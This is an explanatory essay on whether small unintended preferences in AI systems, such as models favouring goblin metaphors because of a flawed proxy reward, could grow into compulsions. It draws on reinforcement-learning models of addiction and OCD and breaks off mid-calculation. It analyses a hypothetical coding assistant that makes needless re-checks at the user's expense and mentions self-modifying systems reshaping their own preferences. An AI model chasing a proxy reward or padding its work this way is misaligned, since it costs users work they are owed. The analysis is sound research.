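# Could Small Value Quirks Grow into Compulsions as AI Systems Get More Compute or Optimization?

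## What counts as a quirk, a compulsion and more optimization

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's language models developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training signal that gave high scores to metaphors with creatures in them, which no one had intended. The question is whether a slight preference like this could grow to dominate a system's behavior if developers train the system harder, let it search through more answers, give it longer tasks or allow it to alter itself.

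Psychiatrists see a similar kind of growth in addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), where a behaviour outgrows its original purpose. Researchers model both conditions with the mathematics of reinforcement learning, which engineers also use to train AI systems. The comparison is useful only if the terms mean the same thing for people and AI systems, so this section defines them first.

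### Reward, learned value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make a series of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a basic loop in which an agent observes its situation, picks an action, and then observes how its environment responds. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, often a set of probabilities over the possible actions. The reward is a number that scores each action, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to what to write next.

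Reward is a score for what has just happened, while learned value is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. A chess player who is a queen ahead hasn't won yet, but the position has a high value because it usually leads to a win.

Agents learn these estimates from prediction errors, the gaps between the reward they get and the reward they expected. Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, give the standard form, which in simplified notation is:

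δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Here δ is the prediction error, r the reward, V the learned value of a situation, and α the learning rate, a fraction that sets how far each error moves the estimate. Suppose a lever always gives a reward of 1, nothing follows it, and α is 0.1. On the first press the agent expects 0, so the error is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.1. On the second press the error is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 0.19. After 22 presses the estimate is about 0.9 and the error is down to about 0.1. If the lever then stops giving rewards, the error turns negative and the estimate falls. Liebenow and colleagues also describe how cues acquire value. When a bell reliably comes before a reward, the error moves over repeated trials from the reward to the bell, the earliest sign that a reward is coming.

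In this kind of learning, an agent that receives a single bonus of 0.01 learns a value of 0.01, at which point the error is zero and the estimate stops rising. A small reward can produce a large learned value only if the reward recurs or something goes wrong with the error.

The remaining symbol, γ, is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. A reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 and 90% at γ = 0.99. The horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a rough measure of how far ahead rewards matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

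All of this requires someone to supply the reward. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers use a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what they want. For language models, this score often comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. The signal behind the goblins was also a proxy, for a playful, nerdy style.

### An assistant that checks once too often

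A value quirk is a small learned preference that the designers did not intend and that changes behaviour only slightly at first. Here, preferring something means only that the agent gives up something else, such as time or score, to get it. An arithmetic slip is not a quirk, because the agent has no preference for making it.

Later calculations use the example of an assistant that writes code and can re-check its work before handing it in. Finishing the task correctly is worth R = 1 to the assistant, and training has also left it with a small unintended bonus, ε (epsilon), for every re-check.

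Some checking is sensible even without the quirk. Suppose the first draft has a 20% chance of containing a mistake that forfeits the whole reward, each check halves the remaining risk, and the time each check takes is worth 0.02. The first check cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, so it is worth 0.1. The second is worth 0.05, the third 0.025 and the fourth 0.0125. An assistant without the quirk stops after three checks because the fourth is worth less than the time it takes. With ε = 0.01, the fourth check is worth 0.0225 to the assistant, so it makes that one too. It then stops, because a fifth would be worth only about 0.016. The quirk adds one unnecessary check, with a net loss to the user of 0.0075, less than 1% of what the task is worth.

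The behavior stays mild only while the penalty for a check is larger than the bonus. At ε = 0.019, the assistant makes seven checks and stops. At ε = 0.02, the bonus alone offsets the penalty, so every further check increases the total reward and the assistant keeps checking until it runs out of steps.

An assistant can make more checks without having become compulsive. If faster hardware cuts the penalty for each check from 0.02 to 0.012, the same assistant makes six checks instead of four, with ε still at 0.01. Frequency can also jump because a policy that maximizes reward always picks the better of two options, whether the gap between them is 0.01 or 10. Similarly, counting how often a model mentions goblins doesn't show how much it would give up to mention one.

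The preference could also have become stronger, meaning that ε itself has grown. An evaluator can test this by attaching a penalty to each useless check and finding how large it must be before the assistant stops checking. If that penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.3, the preference is thirty times as strong. This could do serious damage, perhaps more than many compulsions do. But the assistant is still getting something it values, and it still stops when the penalty reaches 0.31.

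A compulsion, in the sense relevant to machines, is behaviour that crowds out other goals and persists even when it no longer benefits the agent and goes against the agent's own judgement. In *Defining Compulsive Behavior*, Luigjes, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2019) consider a hypothetical person who spends two hours a day turning a light switch on and off, enjoys it, and could stop at any time. They argue that this behaviour is not compulsive, although it looks repetitive and pointless to an onlooker, because the person wants to do it.

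### The clinical meaning

The clearest clinical use of "compulsion" is in obsessive-compulsive disorder. Phillips and Stein's *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)* sets out the criteria of DSM-5-TR, the current American diagnostic manual. Compulsions are repetitive behaviours or mental acts that a person feels driven to perform, either in response to an obsession (a recurrent, intrusive and unwanted thought, urge or image) or according to rigid rules. The person means to reduce anxiety or prevent some dreaded event, but the act has no realistic connection with that event or is clearly excessive. In one of the paper's examples, checking that the stove is off can prevent a fire, but always checking it 30 times before leaving the house is excessive. For a diagnosis, the obsessions or compulsions must also take up a lot of time, such as more than an hour a day, or cause significant distress or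 impairment. ICD-11, the international classification of diseases, as quoted in CISMeF's *Compulsions*, adds that a person may also perform the ritual to achieve a sense of "completeness".

Outside OCD, the term is looser. Luigjes and colleagues searched the psychiatric literature for articles on compulsivity in general and found 28. Ten gave no definition, and the rest contained nine original definitions. Most of the nine mentioned repetition, and about half mentioned bad consequences. Luigjes and colleagues defined compulsive behavior as repetitive acts that a person feels they "have to" perform while aware that the acts don't fit their overall goal.

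Luigjes and colleagues would not call a behaviour compulsive, however dysfunctional, if the person experiences no conflict over it. Under DSM-5-TR, however, a clinician can diagnose OCD in a patient who has no insight and is convinced that the compulsions are reasonable. An AI system could be similarly hard to classify if it re-checked endlessly and defended every check when asked.

Researchers also disagree about what drives compulsions. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the view that compulsions are goal-oriented attempts to get rid of distressing thoughts with the view that they are habits triggered by cues. A test for compulsions in AI systems should work under either view.

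It also has to leave out the feeling of being driven, which Luigjes and colleagues regard as the essence of compulsion in humans. Applied to an AI system, "compulsion" and "addiction" describe patterns of behaviour without implying anything about suffering, anxiety or any other experience. Animal researchers have a related problem, since a rat can't report an inner conflict. *Are we compulsively chasing rainbows?* (George, Ahmed and Gilpin, 2022) recommends the phrase "persistent responding despite adverse consequences" and advises against "compulsive-like" unless further measures support it.

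### Four tests for a machine

**Does the behaviour stop when its outcome loses its worth?** Psychologists check this with a devaluation test. Planned behaviour depends on what an action leads to and how much the agent wants that result, whereas a familiar cue triggers a habit automatically, as Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) explain in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*. In *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025) recruited 500 adults online and taught them to press a key when a cue appeared, to avoid hearing a scream or the scrape of metal on slate. The researchers then turned one of the two sounds down to 15% of its volume, which left little to avoid. In a final round without any sounds, they counted how often people still pressed the key at the cue for the quieter sound, and took those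 presses as a sign of habit.

Suppose a trusted outside verifier certifies that the code is correct. Further checks can find nothing, so with a bonus of 0.01 and a cost of 0.02, the assistant should make none. The evaluator has to make sure the assistant knows this. Silently switching off the reward proves little, because a deployed model whose weights no longer change can't learn from the reward's absence. Continued checking is also ambiguous. If the bonus ε is above 0.02, the assistant has a reason to keep checking certified code, because the certificate removes only the value of the information, not the bonus.

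**Does it fall as the penalty rises?** This test helps settle that ambiguity. If the penalty for a check rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the assistant with ε = 0.01 should drop from four checks to two on uncertified work. An assistant that makes four checks at 0.04 and still makes four at 0.4 is either ignoring the penalty or unaware of it. George and colleagues emphasize the second possibility. A rat that keeps taking a drug despite electric shocks may be less sensitive to pain, or may never have learned that its own action brings the shock. No study of this type from the two years before their article had tested whether the animals differed in their ability to learn that connection. With an AI system, researchers can easily control for this by putting the same penalty on another action and seeing whether the system uses that action less.

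A behaviour may still be compulsive even if it stops on one occasion when the stakes are high. George and colleagues point out that many people with OCD or Tourette syndrome can hold back for a while when giving in would have bad consequences.

The cost test is in one respect clearer for machines than for people, because standard reinforcement learning puts gains and losses on a single scale. A penalty of 0.02 exactly cancels a bonus of 0.02. Liebenow and colleagues doubt that brains work this way, and cite evidence that partly separate groups of dopamine neurons respond to reward and to punishment.

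**Does it crowd out other goals?** WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes gaming disorder as gaming that takes precedence over other interests and daily activities and continues or escalates despite negative consequences. A diagnosis requires significant impairment, normally over at least 12 months, so long hours of play alone are not enough. ICD-11's entry *6C72 Compulsive sexual behaviour disorder* (2026) includes neglect of health and other interests, many failed attempts to cut down, and persistence with little or no satisfaction.

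The machine version of this test needs a step budget tight enough that the behaviour can take steps away from the task. If the assistant has 100 steps for a task that takes 80, and each check takes one step, it can still finish with four checks but not with thirty. The test should measure how much finished work is lost to the checking. A strong preference can crowd out the task just as thoroughly, so the test detects harm better than it detects compulsion.

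**Does it continue against the agent's own stated judgement?** The evaluator asks the assistant, outside the task, whether certified code needs another check. If the assistant says no but then makes the check during a task, its behaviour conflicts with its stated judgement. This test matters because compulsion may arise in two ways. *Operationalization and measurement of compulsivity across video gaming and gambling behavioral domains* distinguishes behaviour that no longer depends on its goal from behaviour that serves a strong short-term motive, such as relief from craving, even though the person knows it is harmful in the long run. A devaluation test can miss the second kind because the short-term motive is still present. The agent's contrary judgement separates this kind from an ordinary strong preference.

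This is probably the least reliable of the four for a language model, because training also shapes what the model says about its own behavior. A model may have learned what a sensible engineer says about checking without any change in how it checks. The mismatch would then reflect two separately learned responses rather than anything like an inner struggle. A model that defends each unnecessary check could still have a compulsion, since some patients with compulsions lack insight into them.

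An assistant has a compulsion under the working definition if it re-checks certified code no matter what it must give up, even when this harms its work on the task and goes against its own advice. When results are more mixed, as they often will be, reporting which tests the behaviour fails is more useful than arguing over the label.

### Four ways of adding optimization

Optimization means selection for a higher score. Extra computing power adds optimization only where somebody spends it on such selection, and there are four main ways to do so:

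- **Training:** developers go on adjusting the model toward whatever scores well, which makes high-scoring behaviour more probable.
- **Search before answering:** the system produces many candidate answers or plans and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
- **Longer horizons:** the system works through more steps before a task ends, or gives more weight to rewards that lie far ahead.
- **Self-modification:** the system changes its own weights, instructions or training data, so that its present preferences help to shape its later ones.

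Training and self-modification can change the checking assistant's ε. Search and longer tasks don't change ε, but they do change how much of the assistant's behaviour it determines.

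## How reinforcement learning models explain addiction

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learned value stops rising once it matches the reward, because the prediction error is then zero. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish proposed that addictive drugs remove this limit. His model shows how a small fault could grow with every use. Researchers later built several models of addiction to address its weaknesses.

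### A prediction error that never reaches zero

The proposal starts from dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once the animal has learned that a cue comes before the reward, the burst moves to the cue, as the prediction error does in the equations. Many neuroscientists therefore think the bursts carry the prediction error. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, and nicotine and heroin raise it indirectly. If a burst means "better than expected", every dose produces that signal, even when the dose was exactly as good as expected.

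Redish represents this surge with a term, D, that learning cannot cancel. In the notation of the earlier equations, the prediction error for a drug becomes:

δ = max[r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D]

Here "max" means the larger of the two quantities. In effect, the rule takes the ordinary prediction error, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and then adds D. Natural rewards follow the ordinary rule.

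Suppose a drug gives a reward of 1 and a surge of D = 0.05, the learning rate is 0.1, and nothing follows the dose. The first use produces an error of 1.05, so the learned value rises from 0 to 0.105. At this stage the drug hardly differs from a natural reward. After 29 uses the value passes 1, and under the ordinary rule negative errors would soon stop it from rising much further. But the error for the drug can't fall below 0.05, so every further use adds another 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the value grows without limit.

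| Number of uses | Natural reward of 1 | Drug, if D is just extra reward | Drug, under Redish's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 5.86 |

The drug's value grows endlessly because the "max" keeps the error from falling below a fixed minimum. In the middle column, where D only counts as extra reward, the drug's value settles at 1.05. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) make the same point in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, where they say that without the "max", the drug's value settles after a few learning steps.

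After 1,000 uses, the agent acts as if a dose were worth 5.86, although each dose still delivers a reward of 1. Redish compares this kind of learned value to "wanting" a drug, which the psychologists Robinson and Berridge distinguish from liking it.

Redish's agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to its learned value. Offered the drug or a natural reward worth 3, it would pick the drug 31% of the time after 100 uses and 66% of the time after 1,000. A fixed cost also matters less as the drug's learned value grows. A cost of 0.5 is half the drug's value when that value is 1, but less than 9% of it when the value is 5.86. Redish therefore expects users to respond less to price the longer they use the drug, and expects vouchers that reward abstinence to work best early on. In the economic theory of "rational addiction", by contrast, users maximize value all along but discount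 the distant benefits of quitting. That theory predicts that they respond to price much as they do with other goods.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that a drug's value grows forever in a real brain. He also simulated a version of the model in which dopamine loses 1% of its effect with each dose. The simulated behaviour was similar, but the values stayed finite. In the example above, the increments from D would add up to at most 0.5 under this version.

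If cocaine produces dopamine by itself, experienced users should show two dopamine bursts, one at the cue and one at the drug. A fully expected natural reward produces a burst only at the cue. Phillips and colleagues had already found both bursts in rats given cocaine in 2003, which gave this prediction some support. *Disordered gambling* (Clark, 2014) describes the evidence in humans as more equivocal.

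Some Parkinson's patients who take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on dopamine receptors, develop sudden problems with gambling, sex, shopping or eating. Liebenow and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 patients in which these drugs raised the odds of such a disorder by a factor of 2 to 3.5. This supports a link between dopamine and excessive behaviour, but it doesn't show that the error has a lower limit.

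### The blocking test

Researchers can test for this floor. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone comes before food, and an experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the food. The rat learns little or nothing about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. If the reward is cocaine instead of food, and cocaine always produces a positive error, the light should gain value anyway.

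Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007, in an experiment that Dezfouli and colleagues describe. One group of rats first took cocaine with a tone, and another took it with no stimulus. Both groups then took cocaine with the tone and a light together. When the researchers tested the light alone, it had become rewarding only for the rats that had not already learned about the tone. In the other group, learning about the tone had blocked learning about the light, so cocaine behaved like an ordinary reward.

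Dezfouli and colleagues conclude that the prediction was wrong, but the experiment is stronger evidence against a large D than against a small one. With D = 0.05, and if the values of the two cues simply add up, 20 pairings would give the light a value of about 0.5 in the other rats but only 0.1 in the tone-trained rats, which a behavioural test could miss. However, a smaller D also makes addiction develop more slowly in the model, because the drug's value rises by only αD per use.

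The floor causes a second problem, which may be worse. Suppose each dose gives a reward of 1 and then leads to a punishment of 10. The ordinary error is about −9, but the rule replaces it with zero, and the value of the drug still rises. Under this rule, a new user would be as indifferent to the punishment as a long-term user. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* objects that animals become insensitive to a drug's harm only after prolonged use.

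The model also has trouble explaining gambling, because a slot machine delivers no drug. Clark notes that the original model seems to give drugs a unique power to cause addiction. A later version adds two routes for gambling. In the first, a big early win produces a large positive error. In the second, the gambler may explain away later losses as special cases, so the losses don't simply undo what the gambler learned from the win. In one group of people with gambling disorder, 26% recalled a big win the first time they gambled, averaging $620. These memories may be selective, but the second route doesn't depend on them, because a value can stay too high when the agent fails to unlearn it, even if nothing keeps pushing it up.

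Clark also questions how far drugs overpower other rewards. Intravenous stimulants raise dopamine in a key reward area at least fivefold, while food raised it by 37% in one experiment. Yet most rats choose sugar over cocaine, even after chronic cocaine use, and only about 10% reliably choose the drug. A large dopamine surge therefore doesn't guarantee a preference for the drug, though Redish's model allows rats to choose sugar if it is valuable enough.

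### Moving baselines and set points

Dezfouli and colleagues had another complaint. In the 2004 model, drug use leaves the learning of natural rewards untouched, whereas people with cocaine addiction often respond less to other rewards, such as money. Their own model measures every reward against a baseline, which they subtract from the prediction error. For a healthy agent, the baseline is the average reward per step. Drug use raises this average and also adds a slowly growing distortion, κ (kappa):

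κ ← (1 − λ)κ + λN

N is the largest possible value of the distortion κ, and λ sets how fast κ builds up. In the simulations, N is 2 and λ is 0.0003, so κ reaches about 0.5 after 1,000 doses and 0.9 after 2,000. With natural rewards, κ decays at the same slow rate.

The drug's value climbs for a long time because the baseline rises slowly. Once the baseline catches up with the surge, the error is no longer positive and the value stops growing. The model now produces blocking, as seen in the rats. It also accounts for the late loss of sensitivity to harm, at least when the harm comes before the drug. In one simulation, pressing a lever brought a shock and then a reward. When the reward was a drug, the agent avoided the lever early on but pressed it after long drug use. When the reward was a natural one, it kept avoiding the lever. Vanderschuren and Everitt had found a similar pattern in rats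 with cocaine and sugar. If the punishment comes after the drug, however, the simulated agent still ignores it from the start, a prediction that Dezfouli and colleagues consider questionable.

The raised baseline also makes the agent less willing to wait for a larger reward. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 after one step or 15 after seven. If it always takes the larger reward, it averages about 2.1 per step. Subtracting that baseline for each step leaves the large reward worth about 0 and the small one −1.1, so the agent waits. If κ adds 0.5 to the baseline, the large reward falls to −3.5 and the small one only to −1.6, so the agent takes the small one. The simulated agents likewise became more impatient as they took more of the drug.

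Later measurements fit the idea that addiction alters learning in general. Research featured by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA, 2019) found that dopamine neurons in rats that had taken cocaine responded less to unexpected rewards. The neurons also kept firing when an expected reward didn't come, which could leave outdated values in place. *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* (Smith) summarizes an imaging study by Konova and colleagues that found weaker prediction-error signals in people with cocaine addiction.

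The two models have opposite implications for whether small faults grow into compulsions. Under Redish's original rule, any D above zero eventually makes the drug's value exceed that of every fixed alternative. In Dezfouli and colleagues' model, a drug with a small enough surge and reward never becomes valuable enough to outweigh a serious punishment, so compulsive use doesn't develop.

*Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) instead places the shift in the internal state that the agent tries to maintain. In a homeostatic model, an outcome is rewarding if it brings the agent closer to a set point, as food does for a hungry animal, and unpleasant if it overshoots. If each dose moves the agent one unit toward a set point ten units away, the agent takes ten doses and stops. If heavy use gradually moves the set point to fifteen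 units away, the agent takes fifteen doses, even though each dose still moves it by one unit.

Biologists call this kind of adjustment allostasis. *From Occasional Choices to Inevitable Musts* (Metin and Sengor, 2012) defines it as a change in the body's equilibrium to meet chronic needs. Ahmed and Koob found evidence of such a shift in the 1990s. Rats with long daily access to cocaine came to need more stimulation to activate the brain's reward system, while rats with limited access did not. The theory of Keramati and colleagues reproduces both this escalation and relapse after a single dose, and new experiments on rats confirmed some of its predictions.

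### Habit or deliberate choice?

Redish's agent acts on a stored value without working out what the drug will do to it this time. Its drug use therefore resembles a habit, and many theories hold that addiction begins as a deliberate choice and becomes a habit. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) uses this shift to explain why people keep taking drugs that they say they don't value. In the paper's model, the brain makes decisions at several levels, and drugs gradually inflate the value of drug-seeking at the habitual level while its value at the more abstract level stays low.

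The psychologist Lee Hogarth disputes the premise in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (2020), arguing that people with addictions mostly choose drugs because they expect them to help, especially when distressed. Suppose someone values staying sober at 5, and a drink at 3 on an ordinary day but 7 after a terrible one. They relapse on the terrible day because their planning system correctly chooses the option with the higher value. They may sincerely regret it the next morning, when a drink is worth 3 to them again.

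Several findings support this account. People with more severe dependence choose drugs over other rewards more often and will pay more for them. In experiments, stress, low mood and withdrawal all make people choose drugs more often, particularly those who use drugs to cope. Psychiatric symptoms also predict dependence, and coping motives partly explain why.

Hogarth finds the evidence for habit weaker. Drug-exposed animals often show habits in simple tasks, but these tend to disappear when the animals have several options or when their responses still earn rewards, as they usually do in human drug use. Most human studies find no greater tendency toward habit in drug users. In the few that do, Hogarth suspects that some participants lost interest and never properly learned which action led to which outcome. Hogarth thinks animals keep seeking the drug despite punishment mainly because they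 value it so much.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes an experiment in which people learned over 96 trials which animal pictures would earn a reward if they pressed a button. A later test measured whether they could stop responding to pictures whose outcomes had lost their value. Cocaine users failed to stop more often, and their poorer performance on a control task did not fully account for the difference. *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation* (Lim, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019) reaches a related conclusion about poor learning. These results weaken the suggestion that the participants were merely disengaged, but pressing buttons for points is very different from buying cocaine.

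In *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine*, rats took cocaine for nearly six hours a day, and the researchers later devalued the drug for some of them by making them associate it with sickness. After 30 days without cocaine, these rats responded as much as the others when they returned to the place where they had taken it, which suggests habit. When a cue signalled that the drug was available, their behaviour was goal-directed. Planning and habit can therefore both contribute to relapse in the same animal, depending on the trigger.

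A person may also keep using a drug despite harm because they learn too little from the harm. Liebenow and colleagues describe a study in which people dependent on heroin learned to earn rewards as accurately as a control group but were worse at learning to avoid punishments. Explaining this result does not require an inflated drug value or a strong habit.

In *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021) agree with Hogarth that human studies have not convincingly shown that habit dominates in addiction, but they propose a mechanism between habit and full planning. Their agent stores predictions about which situations usually follow the current one. If it learned those predictions over years of drinking, they can make abstaining unusually hard, even if the agent takes some account of its goals.

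Holton and Berridge (2014) also look for a middle path in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*. They accept that people can't directly control their dopamine system, but point out that people can't directly control their perception either, yet still have some control over how they act on what they see.

*Addiction as a disorder of belief* argues that drug cues can temporarily change an addicted person's mind, so that they judge the drug worth taking, but that this judgement is unstable. This complicates the test of whether behaviour goes against an agent's own judgement, because the answer could depend on when someone asks.

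### The equivalent fault in an AI system

If the checking assistant's training program mistakenly rewards each re-check with 0.01, the learned bonus levels off at 0.01, however long training lasts. Suppose instead that the program miscalculates the prediction error for each check, replacing any negative error with zero and then adding 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.1, every check raises the learned bonus by 0.001. After 20 checks the bonus equals the 0.02 penalty for a check, and after 1,000 it equals the value of the entire task. If the program kept negative errors and still added 0.01, the bonus would again level off at 0.01.

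A programmer could create a fault like this by discarding negative errors for one type of action, or by calculating the expected reward from records that omit the bonus. But the bonus grows only while the system is learning, so it would stay the same in a deployed model with fixed weights.

Under the other accounts of addiction, the faults would be different. An assistant with a moving set point might raise its target level of confidence each time it reached it, so it would check more and more even though no check was worth more than before. An assistant that fits Hogarth's account would check too much only when circumstances made checking seem especially valuable, and it would stop once it learned that the checks no longer helped.

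## How reinforcement learning models explain obsessive-compulsive disorder

A model of OCD has to explain how a cycle of compulsions, such as repeatedly checking a lock, can continue even though it leaves a person worse off and doesn't act directly on the brain's reward system as addictive drugs do. Two of the models below attribute the cycle to a fault in how people learn from relief. A third attributes it to people having too little trust in what they already know.

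### Credit that reaches further back than blame

*Studying the OCD cycle* (2022), from Japan's Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST), describes a model by Yuki Sakai, Yutaka Sakai and colleagues, in a team led by the institute. The simulated agent's small world has two states, relief and obsession. Sato, Shimomura and Morita (2023) reused this world in *Opponent learning with different representations* and described it in detail.

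In the relief state, an unwanted thought sometimes comes up, such as whether the door is locked. The agent can ignore the thought and stay in relief, or take it seriously and enter the obsession state. It receives a penalty of 1 for each further step it stays there. To get out, it can perform a ritual, such as checking the lock, which adds a penalty of 0.01 and brings relief half the time. It can also do something else, which adds no penalty but brings relief only 10% of the time.

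Once the agent is obsessing, the ritual is sensible. On average, the agent incurs the penalty of 1 once before relief if it performs the ritual, and nine times if it does something else. Its mistake is taking the thought seriously in the first place, because an agent that ignores every such thought never incurs the penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents learn to ignore these thoughts.

Sakai and colleagues changed how the agent assigns credit. Outcomes often arrive some time after the actions that caused them, so many learning programs keep a trace, a record of recent actions that fades with each step. When there is a prediction error, meaning an outcome is better or worse than predicted, every action still in the trace gets some of the credit or blame. In this model, the fraction of the trace that remains after each step is ν+ (nu-plus) for better outcomes and ν− (nu-minus) for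 worse ones. If ν+ is 0.8 and ν− is 0.1, an action two steps back gets 64% as much credit as the latest action for a better outcome, but only 1% as much blame for a worse one.

A simplified calculation shows how this could start a cycle. Suppose the agent always uses the ritual to escape and has already learned what the obsession state costs. With a discount factor of 0.5, being in that state is worth −0.68. Each time the agent takes a thought seriously, three things change its tendency to do so again (on average, and before multiplying by the learning rate):

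- Entering the obsession state is a bad surprise. It comes at once, so it counts in full: −0.34.
- Every failed ritual is a bad surprise of 0.67, but hardly any of the blame reaches back to the original decision: −0.04.
- Every successful ritual is a good surprise of 0.67, because the agent expected more obsession, and much of the credit reaches back: +0.45.

The total is +0.07, so the agent becomes slightly more likely to take the next thought seriously. That leads to another obsession, ritual and moment of relief, which strengthens the tendency again. If both fractions are 0.8, the successes and failures cancel out, the total is −0.34, and the agent learns to ignore the thoughts. The imbalance also has to be large enough. With ν+ at 0.7 and ν− still at 0.1, the total is −0.01, so no cycle starts.

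To look for this imbalance in people, the team had 45 patients with OCD and 168 healthy volunteers play a computer game for money. Some choices won or lost money immediately, and others did so three trials later. The patients learned normally from immediate results but poorly from delayed ones. When the researchers fitted the model to the patients' choices, ν− was much smaller than ν+. NAIST also reports that serotonin-enhancing drugs, the usual first medication for OCD, normalized the balance.

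These results link the imbalance to the diagnosis, but a game about money can't show that the imbalance causes anyone's rituals. Sato and colleagues point out that some of the healthy volunteers had an imbalance in the same direction, so a mild one is evidently compatible with good health. The researchers at NAIST suggest that patients with a severe imbalance may not respond to behavioural therapy alone, which a treatment trial could test.

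In the model, an agent with OCD values the ritual no more than a healthy agent would in the same state, and differs only in how it reacts to the thought. This explanation fits poorly with cases where people have compulsions but no apparent obsessions. It also conflicts with theories in which the compulsion comes first and the person then infers that there must be something to fear.

### Two systems that learn from different surprises

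Sato and colleagues asked whether the same cycle could arise without any imbalance in the memory trace. Their agent has two learning systems and averages the values from both. One system represents each action by what usually follows it, called a successor representation, as in Shimomura and colleagues' model of addiction. When this system learns that relief is good, it raises the value of all the actions that tend to lead to relief, including the decision to take the thought seriously. The other system stores a separate value for each action and updates only the value of the action the agent has just taken.

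The two systems can also learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. Sato and colleagues think this could happen in the brain if the systems connect unevenly to two pathways, one of which learns more from good outcomes and the other more from bad ones. In the simulations, only one arrangement produced the cycle:

| Which system learns from good surprises | Which system learns from bad surprises | Does the cycle develop? |
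|---|---|---|
| Separate values only | Separate values only | No |
| Successor representation only | Successor representation only | No |
| Both equally | Both equally | No |
| Mainly successor representation | Mainly separate values | Yes |
| Mainly separate values | Mainly successor representation | No |

The cycle depends on the spreading of lessons. It did not take hold when Sato and colleagues gave the agent two systems with separate values, one learning mainly from good surprises and the other mainly from bad ones. "Mainly" here means a learning rate of 0.09 in one system and 0.01 in the other.

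The arrangement that fails has a similar effect to the uneven memory trace, because the pleasure of relief spreads more widely than the unpleasantness of obsession. It also makes the cycle hard to leave. While the cycle is running, credit from relief gives a positive value both to ignoring the thought and to taking it seriously. If the agent then ignores several thoughts in a row, nothing good or bad happens, so the value of ignoring them falls toward its true level of 0. Taking a thought seriously keeps its inflated value, so it starts to look like the better option and the agent slips back into the cycle.

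The cycle was fragile in other respects. Over 50,000 steps it ended by itself, unless the researchers gradually froze the agent's predictions about what follows what, or let the learned values fade by 0.1% per step. It also hardly developed when the agent had eight other things to do in the relief state instead of one, though having eight alternatives only in the obsession state didn't have this effect. Sato and colleagues compare an agent that has only one alternative to a person so absorbed in an intrusive thought that they can't think of much else.

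The agent was also less prone to the cycle when it maximized its learned values more strictly. Normally it chose the higher-valued option more often, but not always. When the researchers made its choices ten times as sensitive to differences in value, the cycle took much longer to develop. At fifty times the original sensitivity, the cycle did not develop on average within 50,000 steps. Ignoring the thought usually had a slightly higher value, so an agent that reliably chose the better option rarely entered the obsession state.

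The money game can't show which of the two models is right. When Sato and colleagues ran their agent through the game and analysed its choices with the memory-trace model, the agent appeared to have a short memory for bad surprises, although it had no memory trace at all. Their model does have one advantage over an uneven trace alone, since it also reproduces the weaker planning that some studies find in people with OCD.

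Other evidence is less favourable. The model implies that people with OCD generalize more from good surprises than from bad ones, but an earlier study found that patients generalized less than healthy people from rewards. The model also predicts a particular pattern of choices in a standard planning task. That pattern seemed to appear in a study of 48 patients but not in an earlier one of 32, and 58 people with high OCD scores in an online study tended toward the opposite pattern. Sato and colleagues can account for the conflicting results by adding a second circuit that learns about threats, with the roles of good and bad surprises reversed. They had to redesign the artificial world for that circuit to produce compulsions, and they acknowledge that this may be ad hoc. The result also changed considerably when they altered settings such as the discount factor.

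### Doubting what one already knows

In *Searching for an anchor in an unpredictable world*, Fradkin, Adams and colleagues (2020) propose a different fault, in which people with OCD have trouble using past events to predict what their own actions will lead to and what will happen next. The technical name for this is excessive uncertainty about state transitions, the steps from one situation to the next.

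Fradkin, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting what you already know*, illustrate this with a wallet in a bag. Most people put the wallet in and stop thinking about it. Someone who knows the bag has a hole will keep looking, because seeing the wallet a minute ago is weak evidence that it is still there. In this account, a person with OCD treats much of the world like a bag with a hole. They check, feel sure for a moment, and lose confidence as time passes, which makes another check worthwhile.

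Suppose that every step with an unlocked door costs 1, and that a check costs 0.02 and ensures that the door is locked for that step. After each step there is a probability h that the person's knowledge no longer holds, which leaves a 50% chance that the door is unlocked. The chance that it is unlocked k steps after a check is then:

½ × [1 − (1 − h)^k]

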